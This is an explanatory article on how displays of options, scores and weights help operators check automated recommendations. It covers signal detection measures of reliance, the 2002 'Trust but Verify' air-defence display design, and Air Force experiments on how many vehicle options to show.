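# Displays of options and scores for checking automated recommendations

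## What it means to check a recommendation

An automated decision aid evaluates the actions open to a person and recommends one. Air traffic controllers use such aids to anticipate conflicts between aircraft, and armed forces use them to manage uncrewed vehicles. The person who makes the decision, called the operator, can usually overrule the aid. Some aids display only their recommendation. Others also display the alternatives, the score of each and the reasons for the scores, so that the operator can check the recommendation before acting on it.

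*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated task built around one such decision. An operator must send either a ground vehicle or an aircraft to a search area. The automated aid recommends the ground vehicle as Plan A and lists the aircraft as Plan B. The vehicles differ in arrival time, fuel use and how easily third parties can discover them. For this mission, arrival time counts for 20% of the decision and the other two for 40% each. Thunderstorms and other hazards on the map change a vehicle's figures only if they lie on its path. The operator has 60 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B.

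The two vehicles are the options (military writers say "courses of action"). Time, discoverability and fuel are the factors on which the aid compares them, and the percentages are the weights. A score is the number that the aid gives an option, on one factor or overall. The usual overall score is a weighted sum:

total score = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + (weight 3 × score 3)

The simplest scoring gives 1 to the better vehicle on each factor and 0 to the other. In this mission, the aid rates the ground vehicle better on time and fuel and the aircraft better on discoverability. The ground vehicle therefore totals 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and the aircraft 0.4, so the ground vehicle ranks first. Finer scores can reverse this ranking, even with the same weights and the same winner on every factor. If the ground vehicle is only slightly ahead on time and fuel (0.6 against 0.5 on each)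 and far behind on discoverability (0.2 against 0.9), it totals 0.44 and the aircraft 0.66.

Verification depth is how far the operator follows this chain back. Suppose a storm on the aircraft's path adds 14 minutes to its journey, but the aid adds only 10. An operator who reads only the recommendation cannot notice the error. The ranking and factor scores won't look odd either, because both follow correctly from the wrong number. The operator can find the error by comparing the 10 in the aid's calculation with the 14 on the map. Plan A may still be the better choice despite the error. Gegoff and colleagues deliberately included missions with errors too small to change the right answer, so finding an error in the aid's calculation did not prove that its recommendation was wrong.

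Researchers use "transparency" to mean how much of this chain a display shows. One widely used model, Situation-Awareness Agent-based Transparency, has three levels. The first covers the aid's goals and proposed action, the second its reasoning, and the third the outcomes it projects and their uncertainty.

### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude. A person who trusts automation expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which researchers usually measure by counting how often people follow the advice. They usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Gegoff and colleagues, for example, asked participants to rate six statements such as "I trust the Recommender" from 1 to 5.

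Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but an operator may trust an aid and have no time to engage it, as Lee and See point out, or may doubt it and rely on it anyway because there is no practical alternative. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Higher trust ratings therefore don't show that a display has improved decisions, and if the aid is poor, the display may make them worse.

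People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for these errors, using "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, including failures to monitor it, and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. Experiments on recommendations use the terms more narrowly, with misuse meaning accepting wrong advice and disuse meaning rejecting right advice. Work on artificial intelligence mostly calls these errors over-reliance and under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and found that researchers still define and calculate appropriate reliance in several ways.

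### Telling right advice from wrong

Two proportions describe an operator's performance when the choice is to accept or reject advice. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and the share rejected is disuse. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. The share of wrong advice accepted is misuse, which psychologists call the false-alarm rate.

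Neither proportion means much alone, since an operator who accepts every recommendation has a perfect hit rate but catches no errors. Signal detection theory, which *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out for psychologists, is a statistical framework that separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general readiness to answer yes. When the theory is applied to advice, the operator looks at the display and forms an impression of how good the recommendation is. Right recommendations make a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, and the distributions for right and wrong recommendations overlap. The operator accepts whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

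Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. Zero means that the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong. Bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point midway between them. A negative c means a lean towards agreeing with the aid. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

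The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. An operator who accepts 95% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice has z values of 1.645 and −0.253, which give a d′ of about 1.90 and a c of about −0.70. This operator distinguishes right advice from wrong advice fairly well and leans towards accepting advice.

Separating sensitivity from bias matters because they need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in bias, which a remedy aimed at sensitivity would not correct. Similarly, a display with a rich explanation may raise the hit rate only because it makes people more likely to agree with recommendations. The correct rejection rate then falls, and d′ does not change.

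The formula for d′ is free of bias only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, which yes-or-no decisions alone cannot test. The formula also fails for rates of 0% or 100%, because their z values are infinite. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), another experiment with the vehicle task, used the common correction, which replaces a rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the number of cases. With 25 wrong recommendations in a block of 100 missions, a false-alarm rate of zero becomes 2%. Each additional wrong recommendation caught in such a block raises the correct rejection rate by four percentage points, so this rate is much coarser than the hit rate.

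Studies also define a hit differently. That experiment counted a hit whenever the participant correctly chose Plan A. Gegoff and colleagues also required the participant to judge correctly whether the aid's information was accurate, which produces lower hit rates for the same choices of vehicle.

### When checking beats accepting everything

Any display has a simple rival, which is to accept every recommendation unread. An operator who does so is right exactly as often as the aid is. Call that share r, the aid's reliability. For an operator who checks, and who has two options to choose from,

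accuracy = r × hit rate + (1 − r) × correct rejection rate

Checking improves on blind acceptance only if it leads people to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones, that is, if (1 − r) × correct rejection rate is larger than r × (1 − hit rate).

The more accurate an aid is, the fewer right recommendations operators can reject before checking lowers overall accuracy. Suppose they catch 60% of wrong recommendations. If the aid is right 90% of the time, 100 recommendations include ten wrong ones, and the operators catch six. To improve on accepting everything, they must reject fewer than six of the 90 right ones, so their hit rate (the share of right recommendations they accept) must exceed about 93%. If the aid is right 65% of the time, they catch 21 of the 35 wrong ones and can reject up to 20 of the 65 right ones, so a hit rate above about 68% is enough.

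The table compares two operators with the same d′. The first, from the earlier calculation, accepts 95% of right advice and rejects 60% of wrong advice. The second has no bias, and so accepts about 83% of right advice and rejects about 83% of wrong advice.

| Reliability of the aid | Accept everything | Same d′, leaning towards agreement | Same d′, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
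| 90% | 90% | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 93.3% | 82.9% |

With the 65% aid, the two operators perform about equally well. With the 90% aid, the unbiased operator does worse than no checking at all, so a bias towards agreement is not in itself a fault when the aid is usually right. Even the best criterion yields only about 92.6% with the 90% aid at this sensitivity. To do much better, a display has to raise d′ by making wrong advice look different from right advice.

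Schoeffer and colleagues derive general limits on how accurate an operator's decisions can be. An operator who cannot tell right advice from wrong can at best equal the aid, and only by accepting everything. In their example, the aid is right in seven cases out of ten and the operator accepts seven recommendations. The operator scores 100% if those are the seven correct ones, 40% with the worst selection, and 58% on average with a random one. Frequent overruling also limits the score, so an operator who accepts 80% or less of the recommendations from an aid that is right 90% of the time cannot beat it, however well they choose.

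The formula also explains an apparent contradiction described in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). In many experiments, people with an AI aid do worse than the aid alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice. Both can be true if, for example, an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an operator catches five of its 20 wrong recommendations but rejects eight correct ones. Fifteen of the operator's 23 errors are then misuse, but the operator would have got three more cases right by never intervening. Guo and colleagues therefore split the shortfall from the best achievable result into a loss from following the aid too often or too rarely and a loss from following it in the wrong cases.

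Their framework also sets a stricter baseline by comparing the team with the better of the aid alone and the human alone. If a trained person could do the task unaided with 85% accuracy, outperforming an aid that is 65% accurate would not be enough, and the impressive result in the first row of the table would be a loss.

With four or eight options, an operator can reject a bad recommendation and then pick another bad option, so the formula's second term should count only rejections that end in the right choice. The r in the formula also has to be the share of recommendations that are right. Gegoff and colleagues counted their aid as unreliable whenever its information was inaccurate, even if Plan A was still correct, so blindly accepting the recommendations of their "65%" aid would have been right more than 65% of the time. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If accepting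 wrong advice is five times as bad as rejecting right advice, the break-even hit rate for the 90% aid falls from about 93% to about 67%. An operator in air defence or intensive care may have good reason to check recommendations even when doing so lowers the percentage of correct decisions.

### Why people check less when an aid is usually right

Operators have to decide how much to check before they know what they will find. Engineering models of how people supervise machines assume that people direct their attention according to how valuable they expect information to be and how much effort it takes to get. As Gegoff and colleagues explain, some theorists conclude that it is sensible to check an aid less when it has been reliable in the past. However, checking less makes the rare error more likely to get through. When an aid is unreliable, people check more, take longer and may reject correct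 advice.

The more reliable an aid is, the longer an operator has to spend checking to find each error. If a full check takes 15 seconds and the aid is right 65% of the time, the operator finds a wrong recommendation for about every 43 seconds of checking. If the aid is right 90% of the time, that rises to 150 seconds, because nine in ten checks confirm the recommendation. A display that shortens each check to five seconds would reduce the 150 seconds to 50.

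Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, apply the same reasoning to explanations from AI systems. They see over-reliance as a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of verifying an answer against the benefit of verifying it. An explanation that takes as much effort to verify as the answer alone should then leave over-reliance unchanged, and they suggest this is a reason many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations.

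On this account, a missed error is weak evidence of carelessness. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) argues that nobody can say people rely too much on an aid without first defining how much checking would have been optimal. Extensive cross-checking does not always help, and people often make results worse when they step in to improve on the automation. Ideally, an operator would have a reason to look harder at the particular cases where the advice is doubtful, which an average reliability figure cannot provide. "Trust but Verify", a 2002 design proposal for air defence, based its display on that idea, with deeper checking for less trustworthy conditions.

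## Choosing an interceptor: the 2002 "Trust but Verify" display

When an unidentified aircraft enters the airspace around a group of warships, an officer must choose which of several aircraft to send to intercept it. In 2002, St. John, Manes and Osga proposed an automated aid for this decision in *A "Trust But Verify" Design for Course of Action Displays*. St. John and Manes worked for Pacific Science & Engineering Group and Osga for a US Navy research centre, both in San Diego. The aid would identify the aircraft that could make the interception, plan a route for each and display its evaluation of them all. The officer would make the final choice.

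In the "Trust but Verify" example, the candidates are a radar aircraft and an interceptor, both already on station, and a relief interceptor on the aircraft carrier. Choosing among them takes a good deal of mental arithmetic. An aircraft that escorts the intruder after meeting it needs more fuel than one that only identifies it by eye. The most direct route may cross restricted airspace, and a detour takes more time or fuel. The officer may also want to wait, which means working out, for example, how much fuel an interceptor will have on arrival if it circles for another 15 minutes before it sets off.

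People under time pressure may focus on one or two options and overlook a better one. St. John and colleagues expected the aid to show the officer more options, evaluate each more fully and flag problems that a hurried person would miss. They also assumed that any such aid would sometimes be wrong, so the display had to help the officer check it.

### From 14 factors to four

To find out what the aid should take into account, the designers repeatedly interviewed four former Navy personnel with years of experience in shipboard command. The interviews were unstructured and produced 14 factors, with the more important ones at the top of the list:

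1. type of interceptor
2. weapons aboard
3. the enemy's weapon release line, the point from which an intruder could launch its weapons
4. angle of interception
5. estimated time to intercept
6. enough fuel to intercept
7. enough fuel to intercept and escort
8. availability of a tanker for refuelling
9. exposure to enemy fire on the way
10. restricted airspace on the way
11. the pilot's proficiency
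12. the condition of the aircraft
13. scheduling conflicts
14. logistics

After further interviews, the designers reduced these to four factors for the aid to evaluate: range, weapons, fuel and tanker availability. Weapons is a three-digit number in which each digit counts one kind of missile, so 123 means one Sidewinder, two AMRAAMs and three Phoenixes. Fuel has three values: too little to intercept, enough to intercept, and enough to intercept and then escort for an extended period. Tanker availability has four values, ranging from a tanker that is too far away to one that is ready, and matters only if the interceptor is short of fuel.

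Range is the distance from the centre of the battle group to the best point of interception on the intruder's projected path. To place that point, the aid would minimise the interceptor's journey and its exposure to enemy fire, avoid restricted airspace and, if possible, keep the intruder outside its weapon release line. If the intruder is unidentified, the aid would assume a worst case, such as a release line 100 nautical miles out.

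Combining several considerations in one number makes the display simpler but the aid harder to check. An officer who thinks a range figure looks odd can't tell from the figure whether the cause is a restricted zone, a pessimistic guess about the intruder's weapons or a mistake. Drawing each route on the map would help, but the designers had left that for future work. The display also had no separate column for estimated time to intercept, which was fifth on the experts' list.

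The last four factors on the list vary too much from case to case for a formula. The designers proposed electronic sticky notes for these factors and for anything the interviews had missed. An officer could attach "Inexperienced pilot" or "Needed for other mission" to an aircraft, and the next shift would still see it. The aid would not use the notes in its scores, so the officer would have to weigh them against the total.

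### Conditional Trust

According to St. John and colleagues, most laboratory research on automation failure had concerned two situations. In one, an alarm misses an event or sounds when there is none, as when a car's collision warning reacts to a road sign. In the other, the automation stops working altogether. In both, failure is unpredictable and complete. Operators who cannot tell when an aid will fail have to watch it constantly, which takes up much of the effort the aid was meant to save.

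The designers argued that many failures are partial and that people can predict some of them. One of their examples is a freshly oiled road, which lengthens a car's stopping distance. A collision warning that doesn't account for oil may fail to sound when it should, but a driver who notices the oil can watch the gap more closely.

They call adjusting trust to conditions like these "Conditional Trust", and they sorted the conditions into three groups. Data quality suffers when a communications link is down or weather interferes with a sensor. Algorithm quality depends on how well the aid's method works in ideal conditions, whether its developers planned for the present situation, and what they left out. For instance, an algorithm that predates a new aircraft or weapon may misjudge it. User quality depends on the operator's skill, workload and fatigue. A tired, overloaded officer may be right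 to rely on an imperfect aid, because the aid will probably do better than the officer would.

The designers derived a list of features from these groups. The display should mark missing and unreliable data. It should list the factors the aid uses, with their relative weights, and the factors known to be missing from its calculation. It should also warn the operator when the situation violates one of the algorithm's assumptions, for example because the ships have moved to a new area of operations. The designers were not sure whether or how to display the operator's fatigue or workload.

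A made-up example shows how much such warnings could help. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the display marks 20 of the 100 as doubtful because the data are poor. The aid is right in only 14 of those 20, so they contain six of its ten errors. If each check takes 15 seconds, an operator who checks every case spends 25 minutes and looks at all ten errors, while one who checks only the marked cases spends five minutes and looks at six. If the marks were unrelated to the aid's errors, checking the marked cases would cover only about two errors.

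The benefit therefore depends on whether the display can detect the conditions in which the aid fails. Software can easily detect that a reading is old or a link is down, but has difficulty detecting that a sensor is sending a plausible but false value. Developers can program warnings only for assumptions they know they made. Later researchers displayed the aid's confidence or the context of its advice to test whether operators make good use of such warnings.

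### Qualitative Verification

The designers call checking to different degrees "Qualitative Verification". They hold that an operator should be able to check quickly when conditions are trustworthy and more thoroughly when they are not.

The quickest check is to judge whether the option the aid recommends is suitable. An operator with more time can compare several options and their scores. An even more careful operator can verify the aid's analysis of each option, or the data used in the analysis.

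St. John and colleagues also described ways of using the aid in which the operator does more of the work. The operator could propose an option and have the aid check it by evaluating it, pointing out problems and listing relevant factors. Or the operator could use the aid only to do calculations and keep records, changing the inputs to make what-if comparisons. The question about circling for 15 minutes is a typical example.

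The designers noted that their proposal roughly matched the levels of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described in 2000. Those levels specify how much of a task the machine does, from nothing to nearly everything. The 2002 proposal instead specifies what the person does, which the person can change from one decision to the next while the machine stays the same.

The designers wanted the most essential information on screen at all times, so that even an overburdened officer could check it without touching the controls. Further detail would appear on request. They reasoned that operators become complacent when they stop checking altogether, and that operators are less likely to stop if a check takes only a glance. In later work on explanations, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people verify an answer when doing so is worth the effort, which supports the same conclusion.

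However, the proposal gives two reasons for checking more deeply, and they can conflict. Under the proposal, operators should check more deeply when conditions are less trustworthy and when they have more opportunity or skill. In an attack, an officer may have unreliable data and very little time. The unreliable data is a reason to check thoroughly, but the officer's workload is a reason to accept the aid's advice. St. John and colleagues did not provide a rule for such cases, although an officer would need the aid most in them.

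### Three errors in an invented interception

The aircraft, scores and weights in this example are invented. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is better. A fuel score of 10 means the aircraft has enough fuel to intercept and escort, and 5 means it has enough to intercept only. St. John and colleagues had not decided how their aid would combine the factors, but they mentioned a linear combination as one possibility, so the example uses the usual weighted sum.

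| Aircraft | Range (40%) | Weapons (20%) | Fuel (30%) | Tanker (10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6.9 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 6.3 |

The aid recommends A. Any one of three errors would make this the wrong choice.

Suppose A's fuel reading is 25 minutes old, and A no longer has enough fuel for an escort. Its fuel score should be 5 instead of 10, which would reduce its total to 5.4 and put B first. As with the storm delay in the vehicle task, the scores and recommendation follow correctly from a wrong number. The officer might notice the error by remembering that A has been in the air for a long time and finding the 10 surprising. Otherwise, the officer would have to check the time of the reading or radio the pilot. If the display marked old readings, a warning beside the 10 would alert anyone who glanced at the table.

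Now suppose the fuel reading is current, but A has to leave on another mission in half an hour. Scheduling is not among the four factors. The data, scores and calculation are all correct, so the officer could check them all and still send the wrong aircraft. An officer who knows the schedule will see the mistake as soon as the aid recommends A, but anyone else needs a note on A's row, or at least a list of the factors the aid leaves out, as a reminder to ask about them.

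The weights can also be wrong. Suppose the commander has decided that the intruder is probably hostile, so weapons should count for 40% and range for 20%. C would then come first with 7.3, ahead of A with 6.7 and B with 6.3. The data and factor scores are still correct. The officer can see the weights in the calculation, but has to know the commander's priorities to recognise the mistake.

What-if comparisons can show which inputs are most worth checking. B overtakes A if A's fuel score falls from 10 to below about 8.7, whereas A's tanker score would have to fall from 5 to below 1 to have the same effect. So an officer with time to verify only one of these should check A's fuel. The ranking is also sensitive to the weights, since moving slightly more than ten percentage points from range to weapons puts C ahead of A.

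The example also suggests that better checking involves more than checking more deeply. An officer who examines the raw data will find the old fuel reading but not the scheduling conflict or the wrong weight. A general warning that the aid is less trustworthy than usual would not show the officer where to look. The designers' feature list is more useful here than their general principle because it has separate entries for unreliable data, excluded factors and weights.

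### A table or a shape, on the map or below it

The designers drew four versions of the display, each with a map showing an intruder and five aircraft that could intercept it. They did not test whether five was a good number of options. Later experimenters studied that question using plans for vehicles.

Two versions used a table with a row for each option and a column for each factor, followed by columns for the total score and notes. In one, the table sat below the map, and selecting a row also selected the matching aircraft on the map. In the other, the table appeared in a pop-up window on the map.

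The remaining two versions used spider graphs, which plot the factors along lines from a common centre and join the points into an outline. Each graph began as an octagon representing neutral values. Favourable values pushed the outline outwards in blue, and unfavourable values pulled it inwards in red. One version placed the graphs in a row below the map. The other placed each graph over its aircraft as a small, unlabelled shape that expanded to show values and notes when the officer selected it.

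Tables make it easy to compare options on one factor because they line up the values. In the invented example, an officer comparing fuel reads 10, 5 and 10 down a single column. With graphs scattered over a map, the officer would have to find the fuel line on each shape, judge its length and remember it while looking for the next.

A shape is better for taking in one option as a whole. Aircraft C is strong on fuel and weapons but weak on range, so its graph would have a dent on one side that the officer could see without reading four numbers. The designers relied on the proximity compatibility principle of the psychologists Wickens and Carswell, which holds that information people need to combine mentally should be close together on the display or part of one object.

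A shape can also mislead. If an ordinary four-line spider graph plotted the scores in the order of the table, the area of each shape would be half the product of its two diagonals, or 80 for A, 96 for B and 84.5 for C. The aid's first choice, A, would have the smallest shape. The area does not reflect the weights unless the designer scales the lines to include them, and it can change when the designer reorders the factors. An officer who picked the biggest shape would unknowingly be using a different formula from the aid's.

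The designers rated each version on seven criteria. In this summary of their ratings, a plus means favourable, a minus unfavourable and a zero mixed or indifferent.

| Criterion | Table below map | Table on map | Graphs below map | Graphs on map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the map | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| Reading single values | + | + | + | 0 |
| Combining an option's factors | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Relating options to the map | − | 0 | − | + |
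| Ranking the options | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Comparing options on a factor | + | + | 0 | − |
| Space for the map | − | + | − | + |

The table on the map had the best ratings, with four favourable and none unfavourable. St. John and colleagues wrote that each of the other versions was favourable on only three criteria, but in their own ratings the table below the map also has four favourable, along with two unfavourable. The table on the map is therefore better than that version only in having no unfavourable ratings. Its lead in favourable ratings over the graphs comes entirely from the criterion of ranking the options, which the designers did not explain. Without that criterion, all four versions have three favourable ratings.

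The designers acknowledged that this comparison gave every criterion the same weight. They added that graphs on the map might be the best choice if relating the options to the map was very important. If a plus counts as 1 and a minus as −1, the table on the map scores 4 and the graphs on the map score 2. The graphs would outscore the table only if relating the options to the map counted for more than three times as much as each of the other criteria.

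The winning version also fits poorly with the designers' principle that essential information should always be on display, because its table disappears when the officer has not selected an option. This same behavior kept its rating for map reading at mixed rather than worse. The small graphs on the map come closer to the principle, since their shapes stay visible, although the officer has to select a graph to read its values.

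More importantly, the seven criteria all covered how easily an officer could read and compare what was on the screen, and none concerned catching a wrong recommendation. An officer must be able to read the scores to check them, but can read A's fuel score correctly and still not know that it is out of date.

### What the designers tested

The four experts commented on sketches, and the designers then built interactive storyboards of the more promising versions. Nobody measured how well officers chose interceptors with any version. The ratings were the designers' own judgements, informed by general research about displays.

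Much of the aid was also unfinished. The designers still had to choose the weights and the method of combining the factors, and to evaluate how reliable the algorithm was. They had not yet added indicators for missing and unreliable data, the feature most central to Conditional Trust. They also planned an empirical evaluation of which features promote trust and reduce complacency.

The designers therefore recommended that the depth of checking depend on trust, but they had no measurements of how people actually check. To test the recommendation, an experimenter would have to vary how trustworthy the aid is, make the difference visible to operators, record how far they check in each condition, and count both misuse and disuse.

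St. John and Osga had already used the phrase "trust-but-verify" in a 2000 conference paper with Oonk about managing alert messages, and the group was also applying the idea to target recognition and threat assessment. A later experiment in naval air defence came closer to testing the idea. In *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays* (2005), St. John, Smallman and colleagues had 27 experienced US Navy users monitor a crowded airspace in a realistic simulation and respond to serious threats. An algorithm continuously rated each aircraft's threat and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones.

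The users distrusted the ratings and spot-checked them, which the researchers considered appropriate. The dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats. The timeliness of their responses to threatening aircraft nevertheless improved by 25% compared with an ordinary display, and the benefit was especially large for threats towards the edges of the display. Of the 27 users, 25 preferred the display with dimming.

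This is good evidence that an aid can save people time even if they don't fully trust it and spend some of the saved time checking it. The evidence applies mainly to quick checks. The algorithm directed users' attention rather than recommending one of several actions, so the experiment could not show whether scores on each factor help people catch bad advice. St. John, Smallman and colleagues compared dimming with no dimming, so we also don't know whether users would have checked more if the algorithm had been less reliable.

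It is also uncertain whether the spot checks protected the users' judgement. The users may have caught the algorithm's mistakes by checking, or the algorithm may have made few mistakes that mattered, in which case their judgements would have been much the same without checking.

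## Choosing among vehicle plans: one, four or eight options on screen

The 2002 designers did not settle how many options a display should show. Researchers working with the US Air Force later studied the question in a simulation where one person assigned uncrewed vehicles to a series of tasks. Eight vehicles could do each task, and they differed in quality (the points the operator earned), time, fuel and risk of detection by the enemy. An automated aid recommended one vehicle, and the display showed one, four or all eight.

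Comparing eight vehicles on four factors involves 32 numbers. The researchers' display, the Vehicle Comparison Tool, shows them in one parallel coordinates plot.

### How to read a parallel coordinates plot

An ordinary graph sets its axes at right angles, so it can fit axes for only three factors. A parallel coordinates plot places the axes side by side (*Parallel Coordinate Order for High-Dimensional Data*, 2019) and draws each option as a line that crosses each axis at that option's value.

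The four vehicles in this table are invented, but their values lie within the ranges the Air Force researchers used. Each number in brackets is the height of the line on that axis, from 0 for the worst value in the range to 1 for the best.

| Vehicle | Quality | Time | Fuel | Detection risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 50 points (0.80) | 40 min (0.17) | 18 gallons (0.24) | 45% (0.27) |
| L | 30 points (0.40) | 24 min (0.70) | 10 gallons (0.71) | 16% (0.80) |
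| M | 20 points (0.20) | 30 min (0.50) | 14 gallons (0.47) | 27% (0.60) |
| N | 40 points (0.60) | 21 min (0.80) | 9 gallons (0.76) | 55% (0.09) |

L's line is above M's on every axis, so L is better on every factor and the operator can rule out M. K's line starts above L's but drops below it before the time axis. This crossing shows a trade-off, because K earns more points but takes longer. N's line stays above L's on the first three axes, then drops to the bottom of the fourth.

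Crossing lines show trade-offs only between neighbouring axes. Four axes make six pairs of factors, but only three pairs are neighbours. The lines for K and N cross twice, between quality and time and between fuel and detection. K beats N on both quality and detection, but the operator has to follow both lines across the whole plot to see this. Reordering the axes would make other trade-offs easy to see.

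The height of a line shows where a value falls within a range, not how much the factor matters. If a designer scaled each axis to fit only the vehicles on screen, a difference between 20% and 22% detection risk could fill the whole axis.

The plot can help an operator notice that an aid has left out a factor. Suppose an aid averages the heights. Over all four factors, L comes first with 0.65 and N second with 0.56. If the aid leaves out detection, N comes first with 0.72, and L scores 0.60. An operator who sees both lines will notice that N drops sharply on the last axis and L does not. If the display shows only N, the operator can see that N is risky but not that a safer vehicle is nearly as good on time and fuel.

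The operator still has to do some calculations. In the Air Force task, a vehicle earned its points only if the enemy did not detect it, so N's 40 points were worth 18 on average and L's 30 were worth about 25. K's 50 points were worth 27.5, slightly more than L's. But each trial lasted 480 simulated minutes, enough for 12 tasks with vehicles like K or 20 with vehicles like L. Ignoring refuelling, K would earn an average of about 330 points per trial and L about 504. Nobody could read this off the plot, because it requires multiplying a vehicle's points by its chance of avoiding detection and dividing by the time per task.

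### The single option was the slowest

Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) compared four displays in the first of two experiments with this task. One showed only the vehicle with the most points, one showed the four with the most points, one showed the four that were best on each factor, and one showed all eight. Showing a single option was significantly less effective than the other displays, both in the objective results and in participants' opinions. None of the other three was clearly the best.

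The design of that experiment may have hidden differences between the displays. Participants had no time limit, and with every display they could look up the details of all eight vehicles. The researchers had also balanced the vehicles across the factors, so none was clearly the best choice.

Mostly the same researchers ran a follow-up study, published in 2019, with a limit of 30 seconds for each choice. Participants who exceeded the limit lost 25 simulated minutes. The 12 participants, aged 19 to 51, were volunteers who worked at a US Air Force base. The researchers gave them four equally important goals: a high score, no detections, no fuel violations and no time overruns.

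Participants used two aids. The fuller aid ranked the vehicles on all four factors, while the narrower one left out detection, an omission covered in training. Each aid had three displays, which showed its first choice, its top four or all eight vehicles. Each participant completed two trials with each of the six combinations of aid and display, in varying orders, and trials averaged about 15 tasks.

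Text below every plot showed the aid's first choice. Participants could also hover over a factor to see the values of all eight vehicles, sorted from best to worst, or over a vehicle to see its four values. The displays therefore gave access to the same vehicle data and differed mainly in how much work participants had to do to see it.

The table lists the main differences in standard deviations. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, all of them remained statistically significant except the one for the score, which was borderline (p = 0.05).

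| Measure | Result | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Score, narrower aid | Lower with one option than with four | 1.35 |
| Response time | Slower with one option than with four | 6.42 |
| Response time | Slower with one option than with eight | 2.08 |
| Response time | Slower with eight options than with four | 2.10 |
| Look-ups, fuller aid | More with one option than with four | 1.46 |
| Look-ups, fuller aid | More with one option than with eight | 2.23 |
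| Detections, fuller aid | More with eight options than with one | 1.69 |
| Detections, fuller aid | More with eight options than with four | 1.13 |

Participants who saw only one recommendation still checked it. They hovered over one factor after another to reconstruct the comparison that the display had left out. This took longer, and they rated it as more work.

The participants had no other tasks, and the researchers warned that people who are doing several things at once, or who have even less time, might simply accept the single option. An officer who also has to answer a radio might save time with a one-option display but miss errors.

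Scores did not differ significantly between four and eight options, and the researchers doubted that the difference in response time, about three seconds, mattered in practice. Seven participants preferred four options because the plot was less cluttered and left out poor choices. Four participants preferred eight options because they could judge a vehicle by its position among the others without looking up numbers. The last participant wanted four options with the fuller aid and eight with the narrower one.

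The comparison between four and eight options also mixes the effect of showing fewer options with the effect of letting the aid choose them. Four lines are easier to read than eight, but the shortlist is itself advice from the aid. An aid that ignores detection can leave the safest vehicle off the shortlist, and the operator will never see it, however carefully they study the four shown.

### More detections with the better aid

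Detections increased most clearly with the fuller aid when all eight vehicles were on screen. The researchers had expected more detections with the narrower aid, since it ignored detection risk. They suggested that participants had watched detection risk more closely because they knew the narrower aid left it out, and that eight lines had cluttered the plot.

This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that a specific warning ("this aid ignores detection") can partly make up for a weaker aid. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. No group used the narrower aid without knowing what it omitted, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effects of other differences between the aids.

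Luck also affected the count, because after each choice the software drew a random number to decide whether the enemy had detected the vehicle. Someone who makes 29 choices at 30% risk will average about nine detections, but chance will typically move that number by two or three. Analyzing the risks participants accepted, instead of the detections, would have measured their decisions more directly.

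More detections do not necessarily mean a lower score. A participant who repeatedly chose vehicles like K over vehicles like L would have many more detections but still earn slightly more points per task. Avoiding detection was a separate goal, so these choices would fail that goal even though they might be a sensible gamble for points.

### What a 35% match means

Participants chose the vehicle the aid recommended in only 35% of tasks, compared with the 12.5% expected from choosing at random among eight vehicles. They chose the recommended vehicle more often when the fuller aid showed a single option than in any condition with the narrower aid.

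The researchers called this measure "agent reliance" but cautioned that a match may be a coincidence. An operator who works out the best vehicle without using the aid will often agree with a good aid. They also suspected that some participants took the fuller aid's recommendation because they were running out of time. That would be reliance, but from haste rather than a judgement that the advice was good.

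A mismatch is just as hard to interpret. Participants had four equally important goals but no rule for trading one against another, so two careful people could choose different vehicles. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can count disuse or calculate a hit rate, a correct rejection rate or d′ from these results. A comparison with the score from accepting every recommendation would have helped, but the researchers did not report one.

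The comments give a better idea of why participants did not follow the recommendations. Several thought that the fuller aid gave too much weight to remaining fuel, and one wrote that neither aid was trustworthy enough to rely on. Ratings of trust in the two aids did not differ significantly, although one aid left out a factor that participants had to consider.

Many participants asked for the weights and thresholds behind the recommendations. They could look up every value of every vehicle, but the display did not show how the aid combined these values. They could check the calculation only by making their own choice, comparing it with the aid's and guessing at the reason for any difference.

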